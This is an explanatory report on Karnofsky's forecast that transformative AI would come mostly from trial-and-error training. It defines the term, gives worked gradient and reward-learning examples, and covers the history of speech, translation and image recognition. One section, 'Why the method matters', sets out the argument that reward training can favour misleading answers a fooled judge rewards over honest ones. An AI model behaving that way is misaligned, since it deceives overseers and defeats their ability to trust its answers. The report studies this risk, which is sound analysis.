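# Whether transformative AI within 10 to 20 years would be built mostly by trial-and-error training

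## The forecast and what it assumes

In trial-and-error training, developers let an artificial intelligence (AI) system attempt tasks and adjust it according to how well it did, instead of writing down how to do them. Most AI development today works this way. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered whether this will last in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He wrote that if AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives within 10 to 20 years, the odds are high that trial-and-error training will account for "at least a big part" of AI development.

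"At least a big part" is weaker than "mostly". A third of the work might count as a big part, but "mostly" requires more than half, so someone could be nearly sure of the first and doubt the second. Karnofsky also gives no number, and "high" could mean 70% or 95%. The forecast is one sentence in an appendix, and he supports it only briefly, by saying that most modern AI development already fits the category and that the category is very wide.

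80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* discloses that Karnofsky joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 and has a large financial stake in it through marriage to its president. These ties might bias a forecast towards the methods Anthropic uses, although Karnofsky wrote the 2022 essay to warn about those methods.

In the process Karnofsky's essay describes, an AI system attempts a task, at first more or less at random. It then receives information about how well the attempt went, or about what would have gone better, and adjusts itself. After enough rounds it performs well, but nobody knows much about how or why, so Karnofsky calls the process "black-box" trial and error. Because the feedback may include the better answer as well as a score, the description covers any training that repeatedly adjusts a system to reduce its errors. This report uses "trial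 and error" in that sense, which falls between narrower and broader ones.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

"Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of these ways:

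- It could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide in 2016.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

These definitions concern a system's effects on the world. A system could meet them by greatly speeding up a few important sciences, even if it were useless at everything else. It would not need to resemble a human mind or be an "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that can do everything a human can.

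Open Philanthropy's definition of "transformative AI" requires change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so AI that upends several industries would fall short. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

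Much of Karnofsky's writing concerns a narrower idea, which his 2021 series *Forecasting Transformative AI* named PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could transform the world through a feedback loop in which new ideas lead to more and better AI systems, which produce more ideas. PASTA need not be a single system, and Karnofsky expected many, each with its own uses and revenue, whose combined abilities at some point cover everything that used to require a person. That complicates any claim about how transformative AI came about, because developers might have trained some of those systems and written others by hand.

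### A conditional forecast

Karnofsky's forecast is conditional on transformative AI arriving within the window, and concerns the probability that it will then have come mostly from trial-and-error training. Even if that probability is close to 1, the probability of transformative AI arriving in time and being built this way can be small, because it may be unlikely to arrive in time at all. Somebody who thinks transformative AI very unlikely before mid-century can therefore consistently accept the forecast, and if no such AI arrives in time, the forecast turns out neither right nor wrong. Karnofsky's own odds of its arrival were modest in Cold Takes' *Are we trending toward transformative AI?* (2021), at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

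Counted from 2022, "within 10 to 20 years" means by 2032 or 2042. Counted from December 2026, it means by 2036 or 2046. An arrival in 2028 would meet any of these deadlines. The starting date still matters somewhat, because a later deadline leaves more time for another method to overtake trial-and-error training.

The body of the 2022 essay assumes trial-and-error training, and only the appendix estimates how likely that assumption is to hold. Karnofsky supposes that transformative AI is built with methods much like today's, in a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what would happen. Karnofsky calls this "nearcasting" and compares it to asking where a ship is pointing now before asking where it will end up. This helps because a familiar world is easier to picture in detail, and if powerful AI is close, the familiar case is also the urgent one.

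Nearcasting cannot serve as evidence for that estimate, which needs other support. Nearcasting means supposing a world like today's, and since today's AI is built by trial and error, it follows almost automatically that AI in the supposed world is too. Karnofsky concedes part of this in a footnote, where he gives the nearcasting frame as one reason for assuming trial-and-error methods.

It is also uncertain how well nearcasting fits the way AI will develop. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* contrasts two paths. On one, AGI arrives in a world whose main institutions have barely changed. On the other, AI speeds up the economy and becomes a much larger political issue before anyone can build AGI. Nearcasting suits the first path, but on the second, governments and AI systems may change how people build AI before AGI is possible.

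### Learned systems and written ones

A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or codes that stand for words), pass through layers of simple units, and come out as an answer. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. These weights make up most of the parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is noise. After training, what the network can do depends on their values, but a person who looks at them sees little more than a long list of numbers.

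*Gradient descent* is the usual way to find good values for a network's parameters. Developers choose a "loss", a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased. The computer moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with fresh examples. Each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and predicts wx for an input x. If w = 1, x = 2 and the correct answer y is 6, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2(wx − y)x = −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w to 1.8. The prediction becomes 3.6 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Because the gradient gives a direction for each correction, the method is far faster than blind guessing.

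*Symbolic AI* uses rules and facts that people wrote and can read. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is close to this. In Karnofsky's simplified account, it checked where each legal move would lead and scored the resulting positions by rules that people had coded, such as nine points for capturing a queen. Karnofsky grants that this search was itself a trial-and-error process, since it tried out moves and discarded the bad ones, but it only chose moves within a program that people had written. AlphaZero, a later program that mastered chess and Go, started with random moves, played against itself a huge number of times, and adjusted its network after each win or loss. The resulting network has no rules that people can read, such as one about controlling the centre of the board.

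The makers of a *fully specified design* state in advance what the system must do and how it does it, ideally with a proof that it complies. For example, a sorting program must output exactly the items of the input, in ascending order, and a programmer can prove that a given program does this for every possible list. Readable rules alone don't make a design fully specified. Deep Blue's rules were readable, but they came with no proof that following them wins games. For a system that is supposed to advance science, even stating exactly what it must do is much harder than it is for sorting.

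### Three ways to measure "mostly"

Real systems often mix these approaches. Karnofsky points out that AlphaZero, for example, has important hand-programmed parts alongside its network. A claim that developers built a system "mostly" by trial and error therefore needs a way to measure "mostly", and there are at least three.

The easiest measure to calculate is the share of the computing power used to make the system that went into training. Its weakness is that writing rules takes people's time but hardly any processor time, so the share is near 100% for almost any system that contains a large trained network.

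Development effort is measured in working hours, or in the money that pays for them. This measure requires deciding how to classify the work of engineers who write the training software by hand. In his sketch, Karnofsky counts it as trial and error because it goes into building something that can learn. That seems right, since the relevant distinction is between writing down how to do the task and setting up a system to learn it.

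The third measure is where the system's abilities come from, judged by how much it could still do without its trained part and how much that part could do alone. This comes closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to apply because the parts may depend on each other. A car can't drive without its engine or without its wheels, so there is no good answer to which of them supplies most of the motion.

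The three measures can give very different results. In an invented example, a company builds a system that designs battery materials. A trained network proposes compounds, and a hand-written chemistry program rejects those it calculates would be unstable. Training the network used 95% of the computing power. The hand-written program took 700 of the project's 1,000 person-years, which leaves 30% of the effort for trial and error. On 100 test problems, the whole system solves 80. The network without the checks solves 30, and so does the chemistry program when it receives random compounds instead of the network's proposals. The company therefore built the system mostly by trial and error as measured by computing power, but not as measured by effort, and the result is a tie as measured by source of abilities. Karnofsky's weaker phrase, "at least a big part", arguably holds on all three measures.

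### An earlier claim: prosaic AGI

In 2016, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a related idea, "prosaic AGI". This is a system that can replicate human behaviour, which developers build by extending known techniques with more computing power and a great deal of tuning, without discovering any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, and much higher if powerful AI came soon, and thought developers would most likely train a superhuman version by rewarding it for good results.

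Those odds can't be compared directly with Karnofsky's "high", because the two claims differ. Christiano's figure is a minimum, and it does not assume that AGI will arrive. More importantly, prosaic AGI is about whether AGI needs new ideas, while Karnofsky's forecast is about whether it is built by trial and error. Suppose that in 2035 somebody discovers a new kind of learning system, unlike today's networks and adjusted by a method unrelated to gradient descent. If it became the first AGI, that AGI would not be prosaic, but Karnofsky's forecast would still hold, because developers would have built it by letting it attempt tasks and adjusting it according to the results. In principle, AGI could also be prosaic without any learning, if somebody built it by writing enough rules of a familiar kind. But Christiano plainly had learning systems in mind, and took it as a lesson of the previous 30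 years that learning algorithms with plenty of computing power do surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think. Leaving the rule-writing case aside, trial and error is the safer bet, because it includes both prosaic AGI and AGI built from new kinds of learning system.

### Why the method matters

Karnofsky's interest in the method comes from an argument that it is dangerous. A person who trains a system by rewarding answers that seem right will sometimes be mistaken, and will then reward a misleading answer over an honest one. Over the whole of training, the rule "give the answer the judge will believe" therefore scores at least as well as "tell the truth", and better wherever the judge is wrong. Training selects for behaviour that earns good marks, and a capable system could earn them while its plans lead to an outcome nobody intended. Karnofsky thinks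 disaster is more likely than not if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and developers take no specific countermeasures. The argument is conditional on the method, and Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* restates it that way, describing the risk as substantial if developers get to such AI through ambitious use of black-box trial and error. Karnofsky suspects that other known techniques carry broadly similar risks, but gives no detailed case for that. For this argument, the source of a system's abilities matters more than how much was spent on computing. In the battery example, the worry would apply to the network that makes the proposals, however many person-years the company had put into the chemistry.

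## What counts as trial-and-error training

In Karnofsky's sketch on Cold Takes, a system attempts a task, receives feedback and adjusts, and the result is a trained system that nobody can fully explain. How broad the category is depends on the feedback step, in which the system receives information about how well its choice performed, "and/or what would've gotten a better ...".

Suppose a neural network is learning to turn recorded speech into text. A score might be seven words right out of ten, and the better result would be the correct transcript. The description requires only one of these, so it fits a system that receives only scores and also one that receives only correct transcripts. It therefore includes *prediction training*, in which a model predicts the next piece of text or other data and then receives the piece that actually came next.

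A single "and/or" is weak evidence of what Karnofsky meant, but his other statements support the same reading. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he says there are essentially two ways to teach a computer a task, traditional programming and machine learning, and he explains machine learning as training by trial and error. His example of a task that particularly needs machine learning is telling pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, for which developers normally supply correctly labeled pictures. His remark that most modern AI development is trial and error would also be hard to defend if "trial and error" excluded prediction training, which produced GPT-3.

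### Machine learning as a search over programs

Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra gives a fuller account of the same idea in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*. She describes machine learning as searching for a program instead of writing one. Her example is noughts and crosses. A programmer who plays the game well can write down instructions, such as taking the middle square if it is free. A programmer who plays badly could instead list every possible strategy, play them all against each other and keep the one that wins most often. The second programmer needs to know what a strategy looks like, but not which strategies are good.

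Cotra's recipe has four ingredients. The *search space* is the set of candidate programs, here every rule that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. The *data* are the examples used to test candidates, here games. The *score* here is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The *search method* is the procedure for finding a good candidate, which here is to try them all.

Trying every plan is hopeless even for this game. The player who moves first has 9 openings, then 7 possible answers to each of 8 replies, then 5 possible answers to each of 48 sequences of replies. That makes 9 × 7⁸ × 5⁴⁸ plans, or more than 10⁴⁰, for the player's first three moves alone. Practical methods therefore start from one candidate, often chosen at random, then repeatedly try small changes and keep those that help.

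Gradient descent is a shortcut for the same procedure. Take the one-parameter network from the previous section, which predicts wx, with w = 1, x = 2 and a correct answer of 6. An explicit search would test w = 0.9 and w = 1.1, which give squared errors of 17.64 and 14.44. It would then keep 1.1. Calculus gives the direction without either test. In a network with billions of parameters, this saves billions of tests per step. Cotra describes the "tries" as implicit, meaning that the method works as if it had tested every small change at once.

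On Cotra's account, training tries out whole programs, each of which is one setting of all the parameters. An answer or a move is only a way of testing a program. The account therefore easily covers prediction training, because even if a network only predicts existing text, the search still goes from one candidate network to a slightly better one.

### Scores and corrections

Researchers in reinforcement learning use the phrase more strictly, to mean choosing actions based on scores, without knowing what the right action would have been. Richard Sutton, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject with Andrew Barto, defines reinforcement learning as learning from the consequences of action, "rather than from explicit teaching". On this view, it is a mistake to apply the phrase to networks that learn from labelled examples.

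The strict usage picks out a real difference. An exam mark depends entirely on what the student wrote, so a student who gets only marks has to try different answers to find out which are good. A sheet of correct answers is the same whatever the student wrote, and a student who has one doesn't need to explore.

"Trial and error" can therefore have at least three meanings:

- In the *narrow sense*, it covers only learning from scores on the system's own attempts, or *reward learning*.
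- In the *middle sense*, it covers any training that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors or raise its score, so it includes prediction training.
- In the *broad sense*, it covers any automated search that generates candidates and keeps what works, even if the candidates are readable programs.

Karnofsky's sketch matches the middle sense, and Cotra's noughts-and-crosses search fits only the broad one. For the trained models at issue here, each sense includes the one before it, so widening the sense can only make the forecast more probable. Reward learning is also narrower than the field of reinforcement learning. Sutton notes that much of the field involves planning by a system that already has a complete description of its problem, without any learning.

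Developers often combine scores and corrections. Cotra describes a setup in which people judge only 1% or 0.1% of a model's actions, and a second model learns to predict how they would judge the rest. The second model learns from supplied answers, which are the recorded human judgements, and the first model then learns from the second model's scores.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the two kinds of feedback have in common. A model must choose among answers A, B and C, of which C is correct. It assigns each answer a number, called its preference, and a standard formula converts these numbers into probabilities, with higher preferences giving higher probabilities. The probabilities are currently 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

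Suppose the model receives the right answer, C. Gradient descent on the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, shifts each preference in proportion to the target minus the current probability. The target is 1 for C and 0 for the others, so the shifts are proportional to (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8).

Suppose the model receives only a reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It picks an answer at random according to its probabilities. The simplest learning rule, called REINFORCE, takes the shift that would be correct if the chosen answer were right and multiplies it by the reward. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, presents this setup as single-step reinforcement learning. On 80% of tries the model picks A or B, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. On the other 20% it picks C and makes the full shift. The average shift is 0.2 × (−0.5, −0.3,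 +0.8) = (−0.10, −0.06, +0.16), which has the same direction as before but is one fifth the size.

The fraction is one fifth because the model has a one-in-five chance of being right. In general, the gradient for a model that receives the answer equals the reward gradient divided by p, the probability of success (*RL2ML*, 2026).

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that a model could close the gap by guessing until it hits the right answer and only then adjusting itself. In the example, this takes five guesses on average, and every adjustment is exactly (−0.5, −0.3, +0.8), as if somebody had supplied the answer. They offer this as a new, though impractical, way to do ordinary training on labelled examples.

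A less wasteful version makes a fixed number of guesses, N, and averages the shifts from the correct guesses only. If each guess has a chance p of being correct, the result is on average 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ of the full shift. With p = 0.2, that is 20% for one guess, 67% for five and 97% for sixteen. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which introduced the method, describes standard reward learning as a first-order approximation to training on the likelihood of a correct answer.

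Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, built a training system on this result. It uses one loss for every stage, from predicting raw text to reward learning. The stages differ only in where the text comes from and how much weight each piece of it carries. For reward learning, the text is the model's own output, with a weight of zero on wrong answers and 1/p on right ones, where p is the share of its answers that were right. They used the system to train a model with 124 million parameters from scratch, mixing the stages instead of running them in sequence. On reasoning puzzles, it was more accurate than a model trained in stages with the same computing budget.

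This is good evidence that prediction training and reward learning belong in one category, which supports the middle sense, but weaker evidence that "trial and error" is the right name for that category. Song and colleagues describe their unified method as fitting a model to a changing supply of data. Someone who follows Sutton's usage could accept all their mathematics and conclude that reward learning is a kind of prediction training in which the model produces its own data.

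### Where the likeness ends

The match also has limits, and the largest in practice is that reward learning can need far more tries. Cotra mentions that large language models choose among about 50,000 words and parts of words. An untrained model that picks evenly among them is right once in 50,000 tries. It makes nearly the largest possible shift straight away if it is given the right answer, but only about once every 50,000 tries if it receives only rewards under the simple rule. *LearnAlign* (2025) proves, for a simple case with one right answer, that the average size of a reward-learning update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of being right. The average update is therefore largest when the model is right half the time, and it falls towards zero for questions that are far too hard for the model. Davis and Recht conclude that this kind of training makes no progress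 if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a correct answer. Reward learning therefore works best on a model that is already fairly capable, which prediction training can supply.

The two updates point in the same direction on a single question, but their totals over a set of questions can point in different directions, because simple reward learning gives more weight to questions the model already tends to get right.

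Also, only the simplest rule learns nothing from failure. Most practical versions subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, which is 0.2 in the example. Picking A then counts as −0.2 and shifts the preferences by (−0.10, +0.06, +0.04). This feedback shows that A was a poor choice but not which alternative is better, so the update raises B, which is also wrong, by more than it raises C. Over many tries, the shifts still average (−0.10, −0.06, +0.16).

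Prediction training and reward learning also differ when there is no single right answer. Suppose that in some text the words "the sky is" come before "blue" 60% of the time and before "grey" 40% of the time. In prediction training, a model does best by giving those words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In reward learning, if the model says "blue" with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so it learns always to say "blue". *SanSi* (2026), which studies a model that chooses among fixed options, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". The paper's remedy is to subtract from each reward the probability the model gave to its choice, which penalizes overconfidence. With this reward, the model got 71.6% to 71.7% of answers right in three runs, about the same as the 71.3% to 72.6% it got in three runs with supplied answers.

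The most important difference for the forecast is probably that supplied answers have to exist already, while scores only require a person or a test that can recognise a good answer. Cotra argues that a model trained purely to copy human work wouldn't have qualitatively different insights from people's, though it could get far more done by running faster and in many copies. Training on human approval could take a model further, because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. Training on real-world results, such as whether a chip design saves energy, could take it further still, to strategies that no human judge would have recognised as good. The narrow sense of trial-and-error training matters more if transformative AI needs such strategies than if it only needs a great deal of ordinary scientific work.

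### Hard cases

*Next-word prediction* is trial and error in the middle sense but not the narrow one. Whether the model "tries" anything depends partly on what the word means. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the correction doesn't depend on which word it guesses. Cotra prefers terms like "search" and "select" to "learn" and "teach" because she thinks the process is generally closer to natural selection than to human learning.

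*Copying a stronger model's outputs* is also prediction training, with the stronger model supplying the answers. Developers may first discard outputs that fail some check, so that the model being trained learns to imitate only those that pass.

It is less clear whether training counts as trial and error when a model copies its own successes. *Limite 1B* (2026) shows that fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE does. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), the match is exact only for the first update after the model produces the answers. That update changes the model, so further updates on the same batch are ordinary imitation of an older model. Updates on a single batch can therefore fall on different sides of the line between the narrow and middle senses.

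*Linear regression* finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. Cotra counts it as machine learning, but notes that it needs no search in the usual sense, because a formula gives the best line directly. With the single data point x = 2, y = 6 and the model wx, the formula gives w = 6/2 = 3. Gradient descent from w = 1, with the earlier step size of 0.05, gets to 2.99 in ten steps. The formula falls outside all three senses and gradient descent falls inside two of them, although both lead to the same answer. So "learned from data" and "found by trial and error" are not quite the same, and Karnofsky slightly overgeneralizes in equating machine learning with trial and error. This matters little here, because no such formula exists for a large neural network.

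Karnofsky describes evolution as black-box trial and error and treats it as the only precedent for producing minds that can develop technology. Sutton distinguishes most work on genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution on a computer, from reinforcement learning, because these algorithms usually select among whole individuals instead of letting one individual learn during its lifetime. Evolution fits the broad definition, and it also fits the middle one if it works by varying and selecting the values of a network's parameters.

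*A search that yields readable code* works like Cotra's noughts-and-crosses tournament. A computer generates candidate programs, runs them on test cases and keeps the best. This is trial and error only in the broad sense, because it doesn't adjust any model parameters.

*A conventional program written by a trained model* is harder to classify. Suppose a language model writes a payroll program in a single attempt. The program involved no search and is as conventional as one typed by a person, but the model that wrote it came from training. If the model writes many versions and an automatic test picks the best, the program also counts in the broad sense. If the first transformative system were a huge conventional program written by a trained model, whether it was built mostly by trial and error would depend on the measure. Training the model would have used nearly all the computing power, but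 the finished program could run without the model.

*Brain emulation*, which runs a detailed copy of a scanned brain on a computer, falls outside all three senses because its makers copy a design instead of searching for one. The search has to be one that developers run in order to build the system. If the trial and error of evolution counted, every program ever written would count too, because evolution also produced the brains of programmers. A system also doesn't count just because it searches while it works, as Deep Blue did.

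*Researchers' own tinkering* also falls outside the broad sense, which requires the search to be automated. Engineers try designs and keep the ones that work, so if tinkering counted, bridges and steam engines would count as products of trial-and-error training too. This requirement could become hard to apply where AI systems do the research, because a program that proposes designs, tests them and keeps the best is doing automated search, even if a person doing the same things would be tinkering.

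| Case | Narrow sense | Middle sense | Broad sense | Can people read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning on a network's own attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Next-word prediction | No | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Copying a stronger model's outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Only in part |
| Linear regression by formula | No | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | If it adjusts a model's parameters | Yes | Depends on what evolves |
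| Search that yields readable code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conventional program by a trained model | No | No | If an automatic test selects among versions | Yes |
| Brain emulation | No | No | No | No |
| Researchers' own tinkering | No | No | Only if automated | Depends on the design |

### Found by search and hard to read

The last column of the table shows whether people can understand the finished system, which is a separate matter from how it was found. Karnofsky's phrase "black-box trial and error" implies both that developers found a system by search and that people can't read the result. The two often go together, as in AlphaZero's network, but not always. The winner of Cotra's tournament comes from a search, yet anyone can look up what it does in a given position. A brain emulation would be unreadable even though nobody searched for its design. Hand-written code can also become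 so tangled over the years that its owners no longer understand it.

In his forecast, Karnofsky writes "trial-and-error training" and leaves out "black-box". The forecast could therefore come true even if researchers learned to read trained networks completely, since the systems would still have come from training. The danger he describes would change more, because people would more easily notice answers that fool the judge, though training would still favour them. Karnofsky expects that work on reading networks may reveal dangerous aims but is less likely to let people rewrite them. Developers might then know that a system was unsafe but be unable to fix it, which he considers much better than not knowing.

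### Whether the category is too wide

One objection is that a category this wide makes the forecast nearly uninformative. If "trial and error" can mean scores, corrections, evolution or a search through code, it is hard to imagine an AI system that would not qualify, so the forecast would be correct under almost any outcome.

The forecast would be true by definition if "trial-and-error training" covered researchers' tinkering or the evolution of the human brain. With those excluded, even the broad sense rules out writing the rules by hand, deriving a fully specified design together with a proof that it works, and copying a brain. The middle sense also rules out systems that come mainly from a search over readable programs. These exclusions apply to real AI systems, since Deep Blue was successful and would not count as trial-and-error training in any of the three senses. The forecast therefore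 depends on evidence about whether the excluded methods could realistically produce transformative AI, even if their chances are so low that the forecast is nearly certain.

The broad definition is a bigger problem when Karnofsky moves from the forecast to the danger, because his argument about a judge who can be fooled concerns reward learning, a narrower category. Some of the worry carries over to prediction training, since a model that learns from mistaken answers will repeat the mistakes. But that model does best by reproducing the answers it was given, and it gains nothing by inventing a new falsehood that the judge would have believed. So even if trial-and-error training in the middle sense is very likely, the kind his argument is about may not be. To estimate that probability, one would also need to know how much of a system's ability comes from reward learning.

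## How earlier fields moved from written rules to learning

In the early 1970s, programs that recognised speech, translated text or interpreted images relied mostly on knowledge that people had written into them. By the late 2010s, trained neural networks led all three fields. This shift is the main historical evidence for the forecast if "trial and error" is taken in its middle sense, which includes learning from supplied answers. But systems built on written knowledge sometimes performed better than learned ones, and some of the systems that replaced them learned from data without any trial and error.

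### Speech recognition

In 1971 a study group chaired by the computer scientist Allen Newell set US researchers a five-year target of building a system that could handle connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstand less than 10% of it. The US military research agency DARPA paid for several attempts. Raj Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the systems his group built at Carnegie Mellon University.

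Hearsay-I (1972) had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, each of which could propose or reject a word. It got 45% of words wrong on average over a range of tasks. Dragon (1974) put everything into one network of possible utterances, with a probability for each step, and searched every path. It got 51% of sentences wrong, against 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Harpy (1976) met the target, with 3% of words and 5% of meanings wrong on a 1,011-word task. Its developers wrote down the grammar, the pronunciations and the ways words run together, and compiled all this into a network like Dragon's but without the probabilities. Harpy searched the network, keeping only the most promising paths at each step.

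Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes the DARPA programme as a contest that statistical methods won against methods based on human knowledge. That description fits the following decades better than 1976, when the best system, Harpy, combined written knowledge with a wide search. Reddy counted the programme among the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made systems both faster and more accurate. But he reported that Harpy's network needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words.

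The statistical systems that took over used *hidden Markov models*, which represent speech as a series of hidden states, such as parts of sounds. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state and a probability of producing each sound. To find these probabilities, a training program works out which states probably produced some recorded speech, changes the probabilities to fit, and repeats. Each round makes the recordings at least as probable under the model as before, so this is trial and error in the middle sense. The same systems also used estimates of which words tend to follow which. Developers mostly got these by counting word sequences in large collections of text. Counting uses a formula, like the one for linear regression, so it falls outside all three senses.

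Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that linguists and AI experts doubted that simple statistical models could represent language. They credit most of the later progress to statistical learning, together with far more data and computing power.

Results on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, show the rate of progress. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives all but the last of these figures, which comes from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). The recordings may differ between evaluations, so small differences between the figures mean little.

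| Year | System | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hidden Markov model | 43% |
| 2000 | Cambridge University, hidden Markov model | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM, at the peak of the older statistical methods | 15.2% |
| By 2015 | Several groups, fairly simple neural networks | 12–14% |
| 2015 | IBM, several neural networks combined | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft, several neural networks combined | 5.8% |

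Errors fell by about 65% from 1995 to 2004, when statistical methods had already replaced written rules, and by about 62% from 2004 to 2016, when neural networks replaced much of the older statistics. The steepest falls on record are therefore differences between one kind of learning and another, and the table doesn't compare written rules with learning.

Microsoft's researchers found that professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong, and said their own system had reached human parity. IBM's *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) measured human error again and concluded that machines were still slightly worse than people on Switchboard, and much worse on calls between friends and family. Accuracy still depends on who is speaking. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington,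 Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the best systems now get about 4.4% of words wrong on a public leaderboard, but that when a modern open system transcribed thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester with non-standard accents, errors made up around 10% of the transcripts.

The hand-made parts of speech recognition systems disappeared one at a time. IBM's 2015 system still used hand-designed sound features and a list of 32,900 pronunciations. Many current systems use neither, and turn audio into words with a single trained model. The change took more than four decades, counting from Hearsay-I.

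### Machine translation

In 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English with 250 words and six grammar rules. Later rule-based systems were much larger but worked in a similar way, analysing the grammar of a sentence, looking up its words in a bilingual dictionary and rearranging the result to suit the other language. In the late 1980s, IBM researchers tried estimating translation probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. Google used the rule-based system SYSTRAN for many languages until 2007, when it finished moving to its own statistical system. It began replacing that system with a neural network in 2016.

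*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that the network made roughly 60% fewer errors than the earlier statistical system on several popular language pairs, based on people's side-by-side comparisons of translations. The gain from moving from rules to statistics is harder to measure. The usual automatic score counted the word sequences that a translation shared with a human one, and researchers found in 2006 that it rated rule-based output lower than human judges did. Some of the apparent advantage of statistics therefore came from the scoring.

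Progress since then has forced researchers to write harder tests. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". *North Small Translate* (September 2026), from the AI company Cohere, described an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the top systems, and the 2026 test as significantly harder.

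### Image recognition

Before 2012, the best image recognition programs worked in two stages. First, hand-designed features such as SIFT described small patches of a picture by the directions in which the brightness changed. A trained classifier then turned these descriptions into a label, so the programs were already partly learned.

ImageNet was an annual competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled examples to train on. Programs had five guesses per picture, and the winners failed on 28.2% of pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, a team from the University of Toronto entered a neural network that learned its own features. It failed on 16.4% using only the competition's images and on 15.3% with extra ones, while the best rival failed on 26.2%. By 2015 the winning network failed on 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for a person who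 had practised the task.

This is the cleanest comparison in the three fields, because the 16.4% and the 26.2% come from the same year and use the same pictures and scoring method. Neural networks came to dominate the competition within about two years, but networks of this type had existed since the 1980s. For more than 20 years, they had lacked enough labelled pictures and fast enough processors.

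### Expert systems

An expert system applies if-then rules that programmers collect from specialists. The best-known commercial success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980. It checked customers' orders, added missing parts (such as a disk drive controller) and worked out how everything would fit into the cabinets. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and the company estimated that XCON saved it $25 million a year.

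New products kept making XCON's rules out of date. By 1987 the system had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers changed roughly half of them every year. A new rule could interfere with any existing one, and 6,200 rules make about 19 million pairs. The company devised a new programming language partly to keep the system manageable.

Configuring computers was also an unusually favourable task, since the manufacturer knew every part and how the parts connected. Doctors and geologists could not state everything they knew, and programs that contained only what they had stated failed badly on unforeseen cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed in 1987. Some researchers decided that the remedy was to write down far more knowledge, which was the idea behind Cyc, a project to record common sense.

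Expert systems are good evidence that rules become expensive to maintain as they multiply. They do little to show that learning beats rules, because no trained system displaced XCON, an expert system for configuring computers. Manufacturers still use programs with explicit rules and constraints to configure complicated products.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

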